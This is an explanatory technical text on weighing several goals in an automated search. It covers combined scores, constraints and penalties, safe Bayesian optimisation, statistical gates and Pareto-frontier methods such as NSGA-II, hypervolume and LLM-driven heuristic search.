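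People can also state the levels they hope to reach and compare candidates by their worst margin relative to those levels, rather than to the ideal. With equal weights and hoped-for levels of 82 for accuracy and 78 for safety, A's worst margin is −8, C's is −2 and B's is +2. B wins, and because its worst margin is positive, it meets both levels. Ceyhan notes that people often find such levels easier to interpret than weights.

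### The geometric mean and compensation

The geometric mean multiplies the measurements and takes a root:

G(x) = (f₁(x) × f₂(x) × … × fₙ(x))^(1/n).

It differs from an ordinary average in *compensation*, the extent to which a strength on one goal can make up for a weakness on another.

| Three scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
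| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic mean lets a gain on one score fully offset an equal loss on another, so all three candidates tie. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so raising one score from 0.1 to 0.2 helps as much as raising another from 0.5 to 1. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero, however high the others are. The model that refuses every request, with 100% on safety and perhaps 0% on accuracy, would have an arithmetic mean of 50% but a geometric mean of 0%.

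Changing units doesn't affect a ranking by geometric mean, because it multiplies every candidate's score by the same factor, but moving the zero point can. On accuracy and safety, C has the highest geometric mean, at 87.2. If the designers recorded accuracy as points above a baseline of 78%, A would score 12, B 6 and C 2 on accuracy, and A would have the highest geometric mean. No choice of weights makes B win under a geometric mean either, because ranking by a weighted geometric mean is the same as ranking by a weighted sum of logarithms, and on logarithmic axes B still lies below the line from A to C.

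Full compensation is right when the measurements are parts of one total. If training and running a model both cost dollars, a dollar saved on either is worth the same. The geometric mean suits goals that are worthless without each other. Gao and Coley's multiplied score for molecules follows the same logic, and Anthropic used a geometric mean in an automated search described in a later section. The drawback is that if every early candidate fails one test completely, they all score zero, however much they differ on the other tests, and the scores can't guide the search. Setting a small minimum score for each test fixes this, but the size of the minimum then acts as another hidden weight.

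The Chebyshev distance, or simply the lowest score, suits cases where the weakest quality limits how useful the whole is. *MINT* (2026) selects a language model's training examples by their lowest score instead of the sum of their scores. When the starting model was badly unbalanced, this raised the reward on its weaker goal from 0.37 to 0.64. *MINT* presents the method as a remedy for imbalance and does not claim that it improves every model.

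### Whether one number can express every goal

All these rules assume that a single number can capture what people want. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. He proposed this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of one numerical reward.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, rely on something close to this but argue for a different claim, that maximising a reward could produce intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food, for example, needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and social skill to mislead thieves. They discuss several goals only briefly, writing that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes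 to risk.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. They argued, among other things, that weighted sums miss points where the frontier curves inward. B shows that this is true, but minimizing the Chebyshev distance, which is also a single number, selects B. The argument therefore counts against weighted sums rather than against single numbers in general.

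Their example of *lexicographic* goals is stronger. Someone with such a goal always prefers the safer candidate, however small the difference, and uses accuracy only to break ties. For a short list of recipes with whole-number scores, a single number can express this preference: 1,000 times the safe-response rate plus the accuracy. If safety can take any value on a continuous scale, no single number can. Each safety level would need its own interval of scores, from its least accurate candidate to its most accurate, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, but a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions. Real measurements have limited precision, so this rules out very little in practice, but it does show that "every goal" is too broad.

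Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals qualify. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of what an agent sees and does, including gambles between histories. A suitable reward exists if, and only if, the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not allowed.
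- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers B to A also prefers a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C.
- *Continuity*: if C is better than B and B is better than A, some gamble between C and A is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

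The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and together they guarantee that a single number can rank options and gambles between them. The fifth lets an agent accumulate that number step by step without remembering everything that went before, so a search that scores each finished candidate once does not need it.

Independence is the axiom that people with several goals break most easily. Suppose someone wants the highest average accuracy, provided that the average safe-response rate is at least 80%. They prefer B to A because A's rate is only 70%. An equal mixture of A and C averages 85% accuracy and an 82.5% safe-response rate, while an equal mixture of B and C averages 82% and 87.5%. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the person now prefers the one containing A for its higher accuracy. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits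 on averages can break both independence and continuity.

The Chebyshev distance can cause the same problem if people apply it after averaging the measurements. With the weights used above, B beats A and C individually, so independence requires B to beat any gamble between them. Scoring each model and then averaging the distances satisfies this axiom. If 40% of tasks go to A and 60% to C, the average distance is 7.4, against 5.25 for B, so B still wins. Averaging the measurements first violates the axiom, because the same mixture then has an accuracy of 84, a rate of 85 and a distance of 3.9, which beats B.

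The theorem shows that anyone who thinks a goal cannot be expressed as one number must reject at least one axiom or one of the paper's assumptions about what a goal is. Some people would willingly reject completeness, because it rules out values that a person cannot compare, or continuity, because it rules out a goal that no amount of another could outweigh. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) urges people who write reward functions to know what they give up by accepting such axioms.

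### Writing the number down in advance

Even if a suitable score exists, people may not be able to define it before the search. Once the four recipes are known, a designer can easily find a score that selects B, and the Chebyshev weights of 0.65 and 0.35 were chosen to do so. Before the search, the designer would have had to decide how much safety to give up for a point of accuracy, at every level of safety and accuracy, without knowing which trades were possible.

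Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient method for constructing a reward from a person's preferences. The reward adds no information to those preferences, so a designer who does not yet know whether B is better than C cannot use the method to find out. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning until someone connects it to a preference. Two rewards that look quite different can express the same goal.

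Vamplew and colleagues' argument is strongest here. They argue that a suitable reward can exist without being feasible to design, and that the people who specify rewards should not be expected to get them right the first time. The mathematicians who kept revising their goals while using AlphaEvolve are an example. Ceyhan gives another from a test on assigning couriers to orders. A user wanted the smallest possible delivery delay and repeatedly asked Ceyhan's assistant to reduce delays further. Three times in a row, the assistant translated the request into another weighted sum. It set up the right problem only when the user asked for lexicographic optimisation by name.

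Vamplew and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the objectives separate, so that people can see which trade-off produced a bad result and change it. In an automated search, this can simply mean saving every measurement alongside the combined score. People can then re-rank the old candidates under new weights without repeating experiments. The saved measurements still won't cover candidates that the search never proposed because the old weights led it elsewhere.

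## Treating some goals as limits

Designers who can't say how much safety a point of accuracy is worth may still know the lowest safe-response rate they would accept. They can then make safety a limit and leave accuracy as the score. This turns the search into a *constrained problem*:

maximise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ cᵢ for every i.

Here f is the objective to improve, and each gᵢ is a measurement that must reach a threshold cᵢ. For cost, the threshold is a maximum instead of a minimum. A candidate that meets every threshold is *feasible*.

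If the safe-response rate must be at least 75%, recipe A is excluded because its rate is 70%. B, C and D meet the limit, and B has the highest accuracy of the three, at 84%. The loop that started from D and then tested C, B and A would now accept C and B, reject A and finish with B.

Moving the floor changes the winner:

| Floor on the safe-response rate (%) | Most accurate feasible recipe |
|---|---|
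| 70 or lower | A |
| Above 70, up to 80 | B |
| Above 80, up to 95 | C |
| Above 95 | None |

The *epsilon-constraint method* solves the problem repeatedly with different thresholds. It can find every candidate on the Pareto frontier, including those in dents that a weighted sum misses. With the floor at B's own rate of 80%, for example, only a recipe that is at least as safe and more accurate could beat B, and such a recipe would dominate it. A recipe with an accuracy of 84% and a rate of 76% would tie with B at a floor of 75%, so the search should break ties in favour of the safer recipe. The number of problems to solve grows quickly as goals are added. Three limits with ten levels each require solving 1,000 problems.

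A threshold is easier to choose than a weight, but every result that meets it counts the same. C's safe-response rate is 15 points higher than B's, yet this makes no difference in the constrained problem because both pass. A rate of 74.9% also fails even though it is almost the same as 75.1%, which passes. Limits therefore suit goals with a real cut-off, such as fitting a model into a phone's memory.

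### The form of a penalty

Many search tools accept only one score, so people often replace a limit with a penalty. One version adds k(rate − 75) to the accuracy, where k sets the strength of the penalty. Another subtracts k points for each point the rate falls below 75, and nothing if the rate is 75 or higher.

| Recipe | Linear form | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | Shortfall form | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
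| A | 90 − 5k | 89.0 | 87.5 | 90 − 5k | 85 | 80 |
| B | 84 + 5k | 85.0 | 86.5 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| C | 80 + 20k | 84.0 | 90.0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| D | 79 + 3k | 79.6 | 80.5 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

The linear form never selects B, whatever the value of k. The floor subtracts the same 75k from every recipe's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the result is another weighted sum of accuracy and safety.

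The shortfall form selects B whenever k is above 1.2. A is 6 points more accurate than B but falls 5 points short of the floor, so the penalty per missing point has to exceed 6/5. A larger k doesn't change the choice among these four recipes, but other recipes may require one. For example, a recipe with 88% accuracy and a 74% rate would beat B unless k were above 4. A search keeps producing new candidates, so nobody can be sure in advance that a given k is large enough.

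A search that only has to rank finished candidates does not need to choose k. It can rank every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, then order the feasible ones by accuracy and the infeasible ones by shortfall, smallest first. The last rule helps when every early candidate fails, because the search can still favor those closer to feasibility. Ferreira and colleagues' experiments had no such rule for their memory cap and gave every run over 80 gigabytes the same terrible score.

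### Multipliers and the duality gap

The k in the linear form is called a *Lagrange multiplier* and is usually written λ. It sets how much weight the limit carries in the score. In the Lagrangian method, an algorithm adjusts λ during the search instead of fixing it beforehand. The algorithm raises λ while the safe-response rate is below the floor and lowers it, though never below zero, while the rate is above the floor.

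For each price, let d(λ) be the highest score that any recipe achieves:

d(λ) = max over x of [accuracy(x) + λ(rate(x) − 75)].

B is feasible, so its safety term is never negative and its score is at least its accuracy, which means d(λ) is never lower than 84. The same reasoning applies to every feasible recipe, so the lowest value of d(λ) is an upper limit on the accuracy of any feasible recipe. A has the highest score up to λ = 0.4, and C has it from there on. At 0.4 they both score 88, while B scores 86. The lowest value of d(λ) is therefore 88, and the best feasible accuracy is 84. The difference of 4 points is the *duality gap*.

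A mixture of models could achieve the missing 4 points. Sending 80% of tasks to A and 20% to C gives an average accuracy of 88% and an average safe-response rate of exactly 75%. For such mixtures, the multiplier of 0.4 is also the number of accuracy points lost for each point added to the safety floor, so raising the floor from 75% to 76% lowers the best average accuracy from 88% to 87.6%. The gap matters when people need a single model, because then no multiplier leads to B. In problems without dents, the gap is normally zero and the right multiplier leads to the best feasible candidate.

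The gap can also stop the Lagrangian method from settling. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, rises by 0.02 for each point below the floor, and falls by 0.02 for each point above it. A is 5 points short, so each pick of A raises the multiplier by 0.1. Once the multiplier is high enough, the algorithm picks C, which is 20 points above the floor. The multiplier then drops by 0.4, and the algorithm goes back to A. It picks A four times for every time it picks C, which reproduces the 80/20 mixture, but it never picks B.

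### The case against fixed penalties

People who train neural networks commonly handle a requirement by adding it to the training objective with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is often the wrong default if the requirement is non-negotiable. They object to the linear form, not to classical penalties that apply only to violations.

They argue that a suitable weight may not exist, as with recipe B. Even if one exists, finding it can take many training runs, because a weight sets how much of one goal to trade for another, not the level the model will reach. In one example, they wanted at least half of a network's parameters to be zero. They needed seven full training runs to find a weight that came within one percentage point of the target without overshooting, whereas an earlier study had reached such a target in a single run with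 a constrained method.

They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the six largest overshot, giving 75% or more. The Lagrangian method instead needs a setting for how fast the multiplier changes. With the same 20 values for that speed, it hit the target 15 times. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked, but the speed was much easier to set in this experiment. Each constrained run took only about 5% longer.

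Their remaining argument is that limits make teams more accountable. Anyone reading the specification can see that a safety floor has dropped from 75% to 70%, whereas lowering a penalty weight from 0.5 to 0.4 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. This seems especially relevant to automated research, where an agent may adjust dozens of settings overnight without anyone reviewing each one.

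Constrained training has problems too. The multiplier can oscillate, as it did between A and C, and the usual remedy of damping its changes adds settings to tune. A model can also meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, though the same is true of a model trained with a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is more natural for a preference with no clear threshold. In the Lagrangian method, a multiplier that never stops growing is often a useful sign that no model can meet the limit.

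### Strict priorities

The lexicographic goals discussed earlier amount to setting the limit on the first objective at its best achievable value. With safety first, C wins on its rate of 95%, and with accuracy first, A wins. Ties are rare with fine-grained measurements, so the second objective seldom affects the choice. Noise makes this worse, because on a test of 200 requests one lucky answer adds half a percentage point to the safety rate and would override any difference in accuracy.

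A common compromise is to allow some slack. If the search can accept a safe-response rate up to 15 points below the best, the floor becomes 80% and the search selects B. Adding slack to a strict ordering therefore turns it into a constrained problem whose threshold depends on the best candidate found.

### When experiments have to reveal the limit

So far the measurements for every recipe have been known. In a real search, nobody knows whether a candidate meets a limit until someone tests it, and each test may take hours.

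*Bayesian optimisation* is a method for choosing which experiments to run when each one is expensive. According to *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), it combines a statistical model of the results so far with a rule, called an *acquisition function*, that uses the model's predictions to prioritise the next experiment. The model is often a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar settings tend to give similar results. For each untested setting, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past experiments and large far from them. After each experiment, the algorithm updates the model and chooses again.

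One popular acquisition function is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, f*, counting a worse result as zero:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f*)] = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A candidate can have a high expected improvement because its predicted mean is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

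To handle a limit, *constrained* Bayesian optimisation fits another model to the limited measurement and multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the candidate is feasible. *CompModels* (2020) credits this rule to a 1998 paper by Schonlau and colleagues. Suppose that B is the best feasible recipe so far, and that the models make these predictions for two untested recipes, F and G:

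| Recipe | Predicted accuracy (%) | Predicted safe-response rate (%) | Expected improvement | Chance of a rate of at least 75% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 86 ± 3 | 72 ± 5 | 2.45 | 27% | 0.67 |
| G | 84 ± 3 | 80 ± 5 | 1.20 | 84% | 1.01 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. F has twice the expected improvement, but the search tests G first because F would probably fail.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. *Two-step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints* (2021) states this assumption explicitly, but it may be wrong for goals that compete. If F is unusually accurate exactly when it is unusually unsafe, 0.67 is too high.

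The rule also needs a feasible result to improve on. Until there is one, the search can look only for candidates that are likely to be feasible. *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) points out that this can be inefficient, because the search doesn't use the information already gathered about the objective.

### Testing only what is believed safe

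Constrained Bayesian optimisation may test candidates that break the limit, as long as its final answer does not. This is usually acceptable for training recipes, since researchers can delete a model that fails a safety test, but it may not be in a physical laboratory. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) reports that the most frequent failures in self-driving laboratories involve broken constraints and poor models of what is feasible. Agents waste trials on mixtures that separate, set too early or clog the dispenser.

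*Safe* Bayesian optimisation tries to keep every experiment within the limits. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, from 2015, which Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended to several limits at once. It works as follows:

1. People supply at least one setting that they know to be safe.
2. The algorithm models the objective and each limited quantity, with a range of plausible values for every setting.
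3. It marks a setting as safe only if even the pessimistic end of the range meets every limit.
4. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might show more settings to be safe. It tests the one it is most uncertain about.
5. It updates the models and repeats from step 3.

With a chosen high probability, the algorithm is guaranteed never to test an unsafe setting and eventually to get close to the best setting it can safely reach. It will not find a better setting that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones. The guarantee assumes that the measurement noise is well behaved, that each quantity changes smoothly as the settings change, and that people know a numerical bound on how irregular each quantity can be.

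Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the controller of a small four-rotor drone that had to move one metre sideways. In 30 experiments, no setting fell below the safety threshold, which they had defined as a minimum level of performance. They then tried a different controller with a similar limit, and the search moved towards aggressive settings that tracked the target closely until the drone crashed. Performance had been a poor measure of safety, so they added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, and the search then stayed within both limits.

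The assumptions can fail as well. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated problem. It never tested an unsafe point with the theoretically correct settings. But 2,862 runs broke the limit when the width of the plausible range was set by a common rule of thumb, two standard deviations either side of the prediction, and 1,338 did when the bound on irregularity was too low. The drone experiments used the same rule of thumb, so their 30 flights without a violation are encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee that result.

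Practitioners can't easily avoid this by choosing a better bound. The bound is on the norm of a function in a particular mathematical space, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that there is currently no way to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues replaced it with two bounds that engineers can judge more easily, one on how quickly the measured quantity can change as a setting changes and one on how large a measurement error can be.

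In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) used this approach to tune the steering of a real Opel Astra on a test track. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and avoid turning too sharply after a simulated disturbance. For their first run, they assumed that the largest deviation from the path could change by at most 4 metres across the full range of the setting. Under that assumption, if a lap stays 1 metre inside the 2-metre limit and the measurement error is at most 0.1 metres, any setting within (1 − 0.1)/4, or 22.5% of the range, of the one tested also keeps the car within the limit.

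The search improved the driving score by 70% in 15 iterations with one setting. A second run with three settings improved on its own starting point by about 28% in 13 iterations. Neither run broke a limit. The assumed rates of change came from expert knowledge and simulation, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

Noise is another reason to stay well inside a limit. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, adjusted 16 magnets on a Swiss proton accelerator under 224 limits with no safety margin. One version of their algorithm finished twice without interrupting the beam, but another triggered a shutdown. They suspect either a poor model or noise in a sensor close to its limit, and recommend a larger margin. Their model predicts the average reading for a setting, and many individual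 readings can fall outside the limit even when the average is just inside it.

### The statistics of a gate

A *gate* is a pass-or-fail check that disqualifies any candidate that fails it, whatever the candidate's score. A study by Anthropic, described in a later section, used one for capability. A gate usually relies on a limited number of test items, so chance affects which candidates pass. If a gate requires a safe-response rate of at least 75% on 200 randomly chosen requests, a recipe whose true rate is 72% will pass nearly one time in five.

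Many gates check that a candidate has not become worse than a baseline. Suppose the baseline answers 70% of 200 items correctly. The 95% confidence interval is

70 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) × 100, or about 70 ± 6.4 points.

Suppose also that the gate fails a candidate only if its interval does not overlap the baseline's. A candidate that scores 57.5% has an interval from about 50.6% to 64.4%, which overlaps the baseline's interval because that starts at 63.6%. The candidate therefore passes despite scoring 12.5 points lower. This rule can pass a measured drop of nearly 13 points, and it catches a true drop of 5 points only about 4% of the time.

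Testing the difference directly is better. The 95% interval for the difference between two such scores is about 9 points either side, narrower than the two separate intervals added together. But this test would still detect a true 5-point drop only about 19% of the time, so a finding of "no significant harm" can simply mean that the test was too small to detect any.

To show that harm is small, the gate has to put the burden of proof on the candidate. Its designers choose the largest loss they would accept, called the *margin*, and a candidate passes only if the whole confidence interval for its loss lies below that margin. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. With a margin of 2 points and 200 items for each model, a candidate would have to score about 7 points higher than the baseline to pass. A small test therefore rejects almost every candidate under this rule, whereas it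 would pass almost all of them under the "no significant harm" rule.

The number of items needed for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the accuracy and m is the margin, both written as fractions. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a candidate whose true loss equals the margin to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives a candidate with no true loss an 80% chance of passing, which is known as 80% *power*. With p = 0.7 and m = 0.02, n is roughly 8,200. If the candidate is really 1 point worse, which is still within the margin, it needs about 33,000 items for the same chance.

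This calculation assumes that each model answers a separate random set of items. Giving both models the same items, known as *pairing*, can reduce the number a great deal, because only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the models have equal accuracy and disagree in this way on a fraction q of items, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / m².

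About 2,000 shared items are enough if the models disagree on 10% of items, and about 3,900 if they disagree on 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the models would disagree on 42% of items, and pairing would not reduce the number of items needed. Two recipes that start from the same base model will probably produce models that make many of the same mistakes, so pairing should help most in the comparisons that an automated search makes.

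Even 2,000 items may be too many to run on every candidate. A search can use a small paired test to discard candidates with large losses, and save the full test for the few that people might use. The full test should use new items, since candidates that passed the small test may have been lucky on its items.

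## Searching for a set of trade-offs instead of one winner

People often can't choose good weights for a combined score, or a good threshold for a limit, until they have seen which trade-offs are possible. They can instead use the search to find a Pareto frontier and choose from it afterwards. The search then has no single score to maximize, so it needs another way to decide which candidates to keep and build on.

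### One generation of NSGA-II

The classic method is NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It is an evolutionary algorithm: it keeps a *population* of candidates, makes new ones by combining and altering them, and lets old and new compete for places. Suppose that the population is recipes A to D and the objectives are accuracy and the safe-response rate. One generation goes as follows:

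1. The algorithm picks parents by repeatedly drawing two recipes at random and taking the better one, using the rankings from steps 3 and 5.
2. It combines and alters the parents to make four children, H, J, K and L, and the evaluator measures them.
3. It sorts all eight recipes into fronts. Front 1 is the Pareto frontier of the eight. Front 2 is the frontier of what remains after removing front 1, and so on. This is *non-dominated sorting*.
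4. It fills the four places in the next population from front 1, then front 2, until a front has more recipes than there are places left.
5. Within that front, it keeps the recipes with the most space around them, which it measures by *crowding distance*.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Safe-response rate (%) | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 1 | Infinite |
| H | 85 | 78 | 1 | 1.00 |
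| B | 84 | 80 | 1 | 0.78 |
| J | 82 | 90 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 80 | 95 | 1 | Infinite |
| K | 83 | 74 | 2 | – |
| D | 79 | 78 | 2 | – |
| L | 77 | 72 | 3 | – |

The crowding distance adds up, over the objectives, the gap between a recipe's two neighbours in the front as a share of the front's full range. B's neighbours are H and J, so its distance is

(85 − 82)/10 + (90 − 78)/25 = 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78.

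The recipes at the two ends get an infinite distance so the search always keeps them. Front 1 has five recipes, but the next population has room for only four, so the search drops B, which has the smallest distance, and keeps A, H, J and C.

H survives even though it lies below the straight line from A to C, where no weighted sum would select it. B drops out because H and J are close to it, even though no recipe dominates B. This is another reason to save every measurement, not just the final population.

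### Hypervolume

NSGA-II ranks the candidates in one population. To judge which of two sets of candidates is better, researchers usually measure each set's *hypervolume*. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) defines this as the size of the region that the set dominates, bounded from below by a fixed reference point. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

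Take an accuracy of 70% and a safe-response rate of 60% as the reference point. A covers a rectangle 20 points wide and 10 high, B one of 14 by 20, and C one of 10 by 35. These rectangles overlap, and the overlaps count only once, so it is easiest to add up horizontal bands:

| Band of safe-response rates (%) | Recipe reaching furthest on accuracy | Width × height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | A | 20 × 10 | 200 |
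| 70 to 80 | B | 14 × 10 | 140 |
| 80 to 95 | C | 10 × 15 | 150 |
| Total | | | 490 |

A recipe's contribution is how much the total would shrink without it. Without B, the middle band would reach only as far as C and be 10 points wide instead of 14, so B alone adds 40 units. A adds 60 and C adds 150. D adds nothing, because B and C already cover its whole rectangle.

As with the geometric mean, changing an objective's units can't change which set wins, but moving the reference point can. If that point were at 78% accuracy, C's contribution would fall from 150 to 30, and C would go from the most valuable of the three recipes to the least. B's contribution would stay at 40, because its neighbours on both sides set its boundaries. The reference point determines how much the extremes are worth, so people should fix it before the search starts.

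### Choosing costly experiments

When each experiment is expensive, Bayesian optimisation can use hypervolume to choose the next one. The *expected hypervolume improvement* of an untested candidate x is

EHVI(x) = E[HV(P ∪ {f(x)}) − HV(P)],

where P is the current frontier, f(x) is the candidate's uncertain set of results, and HV is the hypervolume. It plays the same role as expected improvement does for a single objective.

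Suppose a model predicts with certainty that recipe M will reach 86% accuracy and an 80% safe-response rate, which would add 20 units to the 490. Recipe N should also reach 86% accuracy, but its safe-response rate is equally likely to be 75% or 85%. The lower rate would add 10 units and the higher one 50, so the expected improvement is 30. Both recipes have the same average prediction, but the search tests N first because its good result would add 30 units more than M, while its bad result would add only 10 fewer.

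This expectation has an exact formula if the search tests one candidate at a time and models the objectives independently. Otherwise, software estimates it by drawing random outcomes from the model. The calculation gets much slower as objectives are added. Laskaris, Brasher and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* that random sampling and newer formulations have reduced this slowdown. They also describe ParEGO, a simpler method that draws new random weights for each experiment and applies ordinary expected improvement to a weighted Chebyshev distance. Over many experiments, the changing weights lead the search to different parts of the frontier.

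Language models can take over parts of this process. In *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models*, Schwanke, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) divide the possible settings into boxes and score each box, partly by how much hypervolume would be lost without the candidates already found there. A language model then proposes new settings inside promising boxes and predicts their results, and the system tests the batch with the highest predicted hypervolume. On 15 benchmarks, this method did better than asking a language model to search the whole space at once, and about as well as standard evolutionary and Bayesian methods.

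Laskaris and colleagues had a language model write the optimisers. Their search ranked each optimiser by one number, the average hypervolume of the frontiers it found. On 12 artificial problems, the best optimiser averaged 0.971 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.869 for a modern version of ParEGO, and took about a sixtieth of the time. The search had used eight of those problems to develop its optimisers, so the result may be inflated. On three engineering problems that the search had not used, another of its optimisers still came first, with 0.985 against 0.971 for the runner-up.

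### Searching for fast and accurate programs

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model*, applied the idea of a frontier to *heuristics*, quick rules for finding good but not necessarily perfect solutions. Their system, MEoH, uses a language model to write heuristics as Python functions. MEoH scores each heuristic on its running time and its *gap*, the percentage by which its solutions fall short of a reference such as the best known solution.

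MEoH chooses parents and survivors by both dominance and code similarity. A heuristic that no other dominates scores zero. A dominated heuristic is penalized by the sum of its code similarities to the heuristics that dominate it, each measured from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). In the paper's example, a heuristic with a similarity of 0.3 to the only one that dominates it scores −0.3, and a heuristic with similarities of 0.2 and 0.6 to the two that dominate it scores −0.8. MEoH is more likely to use the first as a parent and discards the second sooner. A dominated heuristic can therefore survive for a while if its code differs enough from the code of those that dominate it.

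The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, ran 20 generations and repeated each experiment three times. They mainly compared their results with those of EoH, an earlier system that minimises only the gap. The two tasks were packing arriving items into as few bins as possible and finding the shortest route through a set of stops.

| Test | EoH: gap | EoH: time (s) | MEoH: gap | MEoH: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
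| Packing, bin size used in the search | 0.560% | 170 | 0.706% | 20 |
| Packing, larger bins | 0.108% | 218 | 0.411% | 7.5 |
| Routes, standard problems of up to 200 stops | 0.093% | 26 | 0.018% | 2.4 |
| Routes, 1,000 random stops | 2.524% | 263 | 4.208% | 27 |

MEoH's heuristics were about 8 to 29 times faster in these tests, usually with a somewhat larger gap. Stopping a slow heuristic early also makes it faster, so Yao and colleagues cut EoH's best heuristic for the route problem from 1,000 iterations to 100 for comparison. It was still slower than every heuristic on MEoH's frontier and had a larger gap. MEoH also reached a higher hypervolume than versions of the search that used NSGA-II or another standard method to choose survivors.

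Ha, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design*, argue that comparing code misses a common kind of duplicate, in which two programs follow the same logic but look different. Their system, MPaGE, divides the space of results into a grid with four segments per objective and keeps the best heuristics in each cell, so that fast heuristics with rough solutions don't compete directly with slower ones that produce better solutions. It usually draws the parents for new heuristics from one cell and its neighbours. A language model groups the possible parents by how they work, and most new heuristics combine parents from different groups.

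MPaGE's heuristics solve problems that themselves have several objectives, such as finding routes that are both short and cheap. The system therefore scores each heuristic on its running time and on the hypervolume of the solutions it finds. The researchers then evaluate the whole set of heuristics by the set's own hypervolume.

On a route problem with two objectives and 20 stops, hypervolume was 0.911 for MPaGE, 0.756 for EoH and 0.724 for MEoH. MPaGE also led on two of the other three problems, but on a packing problem it scored 0.932 and an earlier system called ReEvo scored 0.996. Replacing MPaGE's grid with NSGA-II's selection lowered hypervolume from 0.913 to 0.860 with 20 stops and from 0.844 to 0.757 with 100. Grouping candidates by comparing their code instead of their logic lowered it from 0.921 to 0.745. MPaGE's own result on the 20-stop problem ranges from 0.911 to 0.941 across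 the paper's experiments, so differences of a few hundredths may mean little, but the drop from changing the grouping is much larger.

### A frontier over test cases

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a system that improves the instructions given to a language model, also keeps a frontier, but each objective is a single test question. The frontier is meant to keep the search from getting stuck, as a greedy search can.

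Suppose that three prompts have these results on four questions, where 1 is a correct answer:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A greedy search would build only on P. GEPA first lists the prompts with the best score on each question, then removes any that another prompt dominates. It removes Q because P does at least as well on every question. It keeps R, which has the worst average, because only R solves question 4. GEPA then picks a parent at random, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which each remaining prompt has the best score, so it picks P 75% of the time and R 25%.

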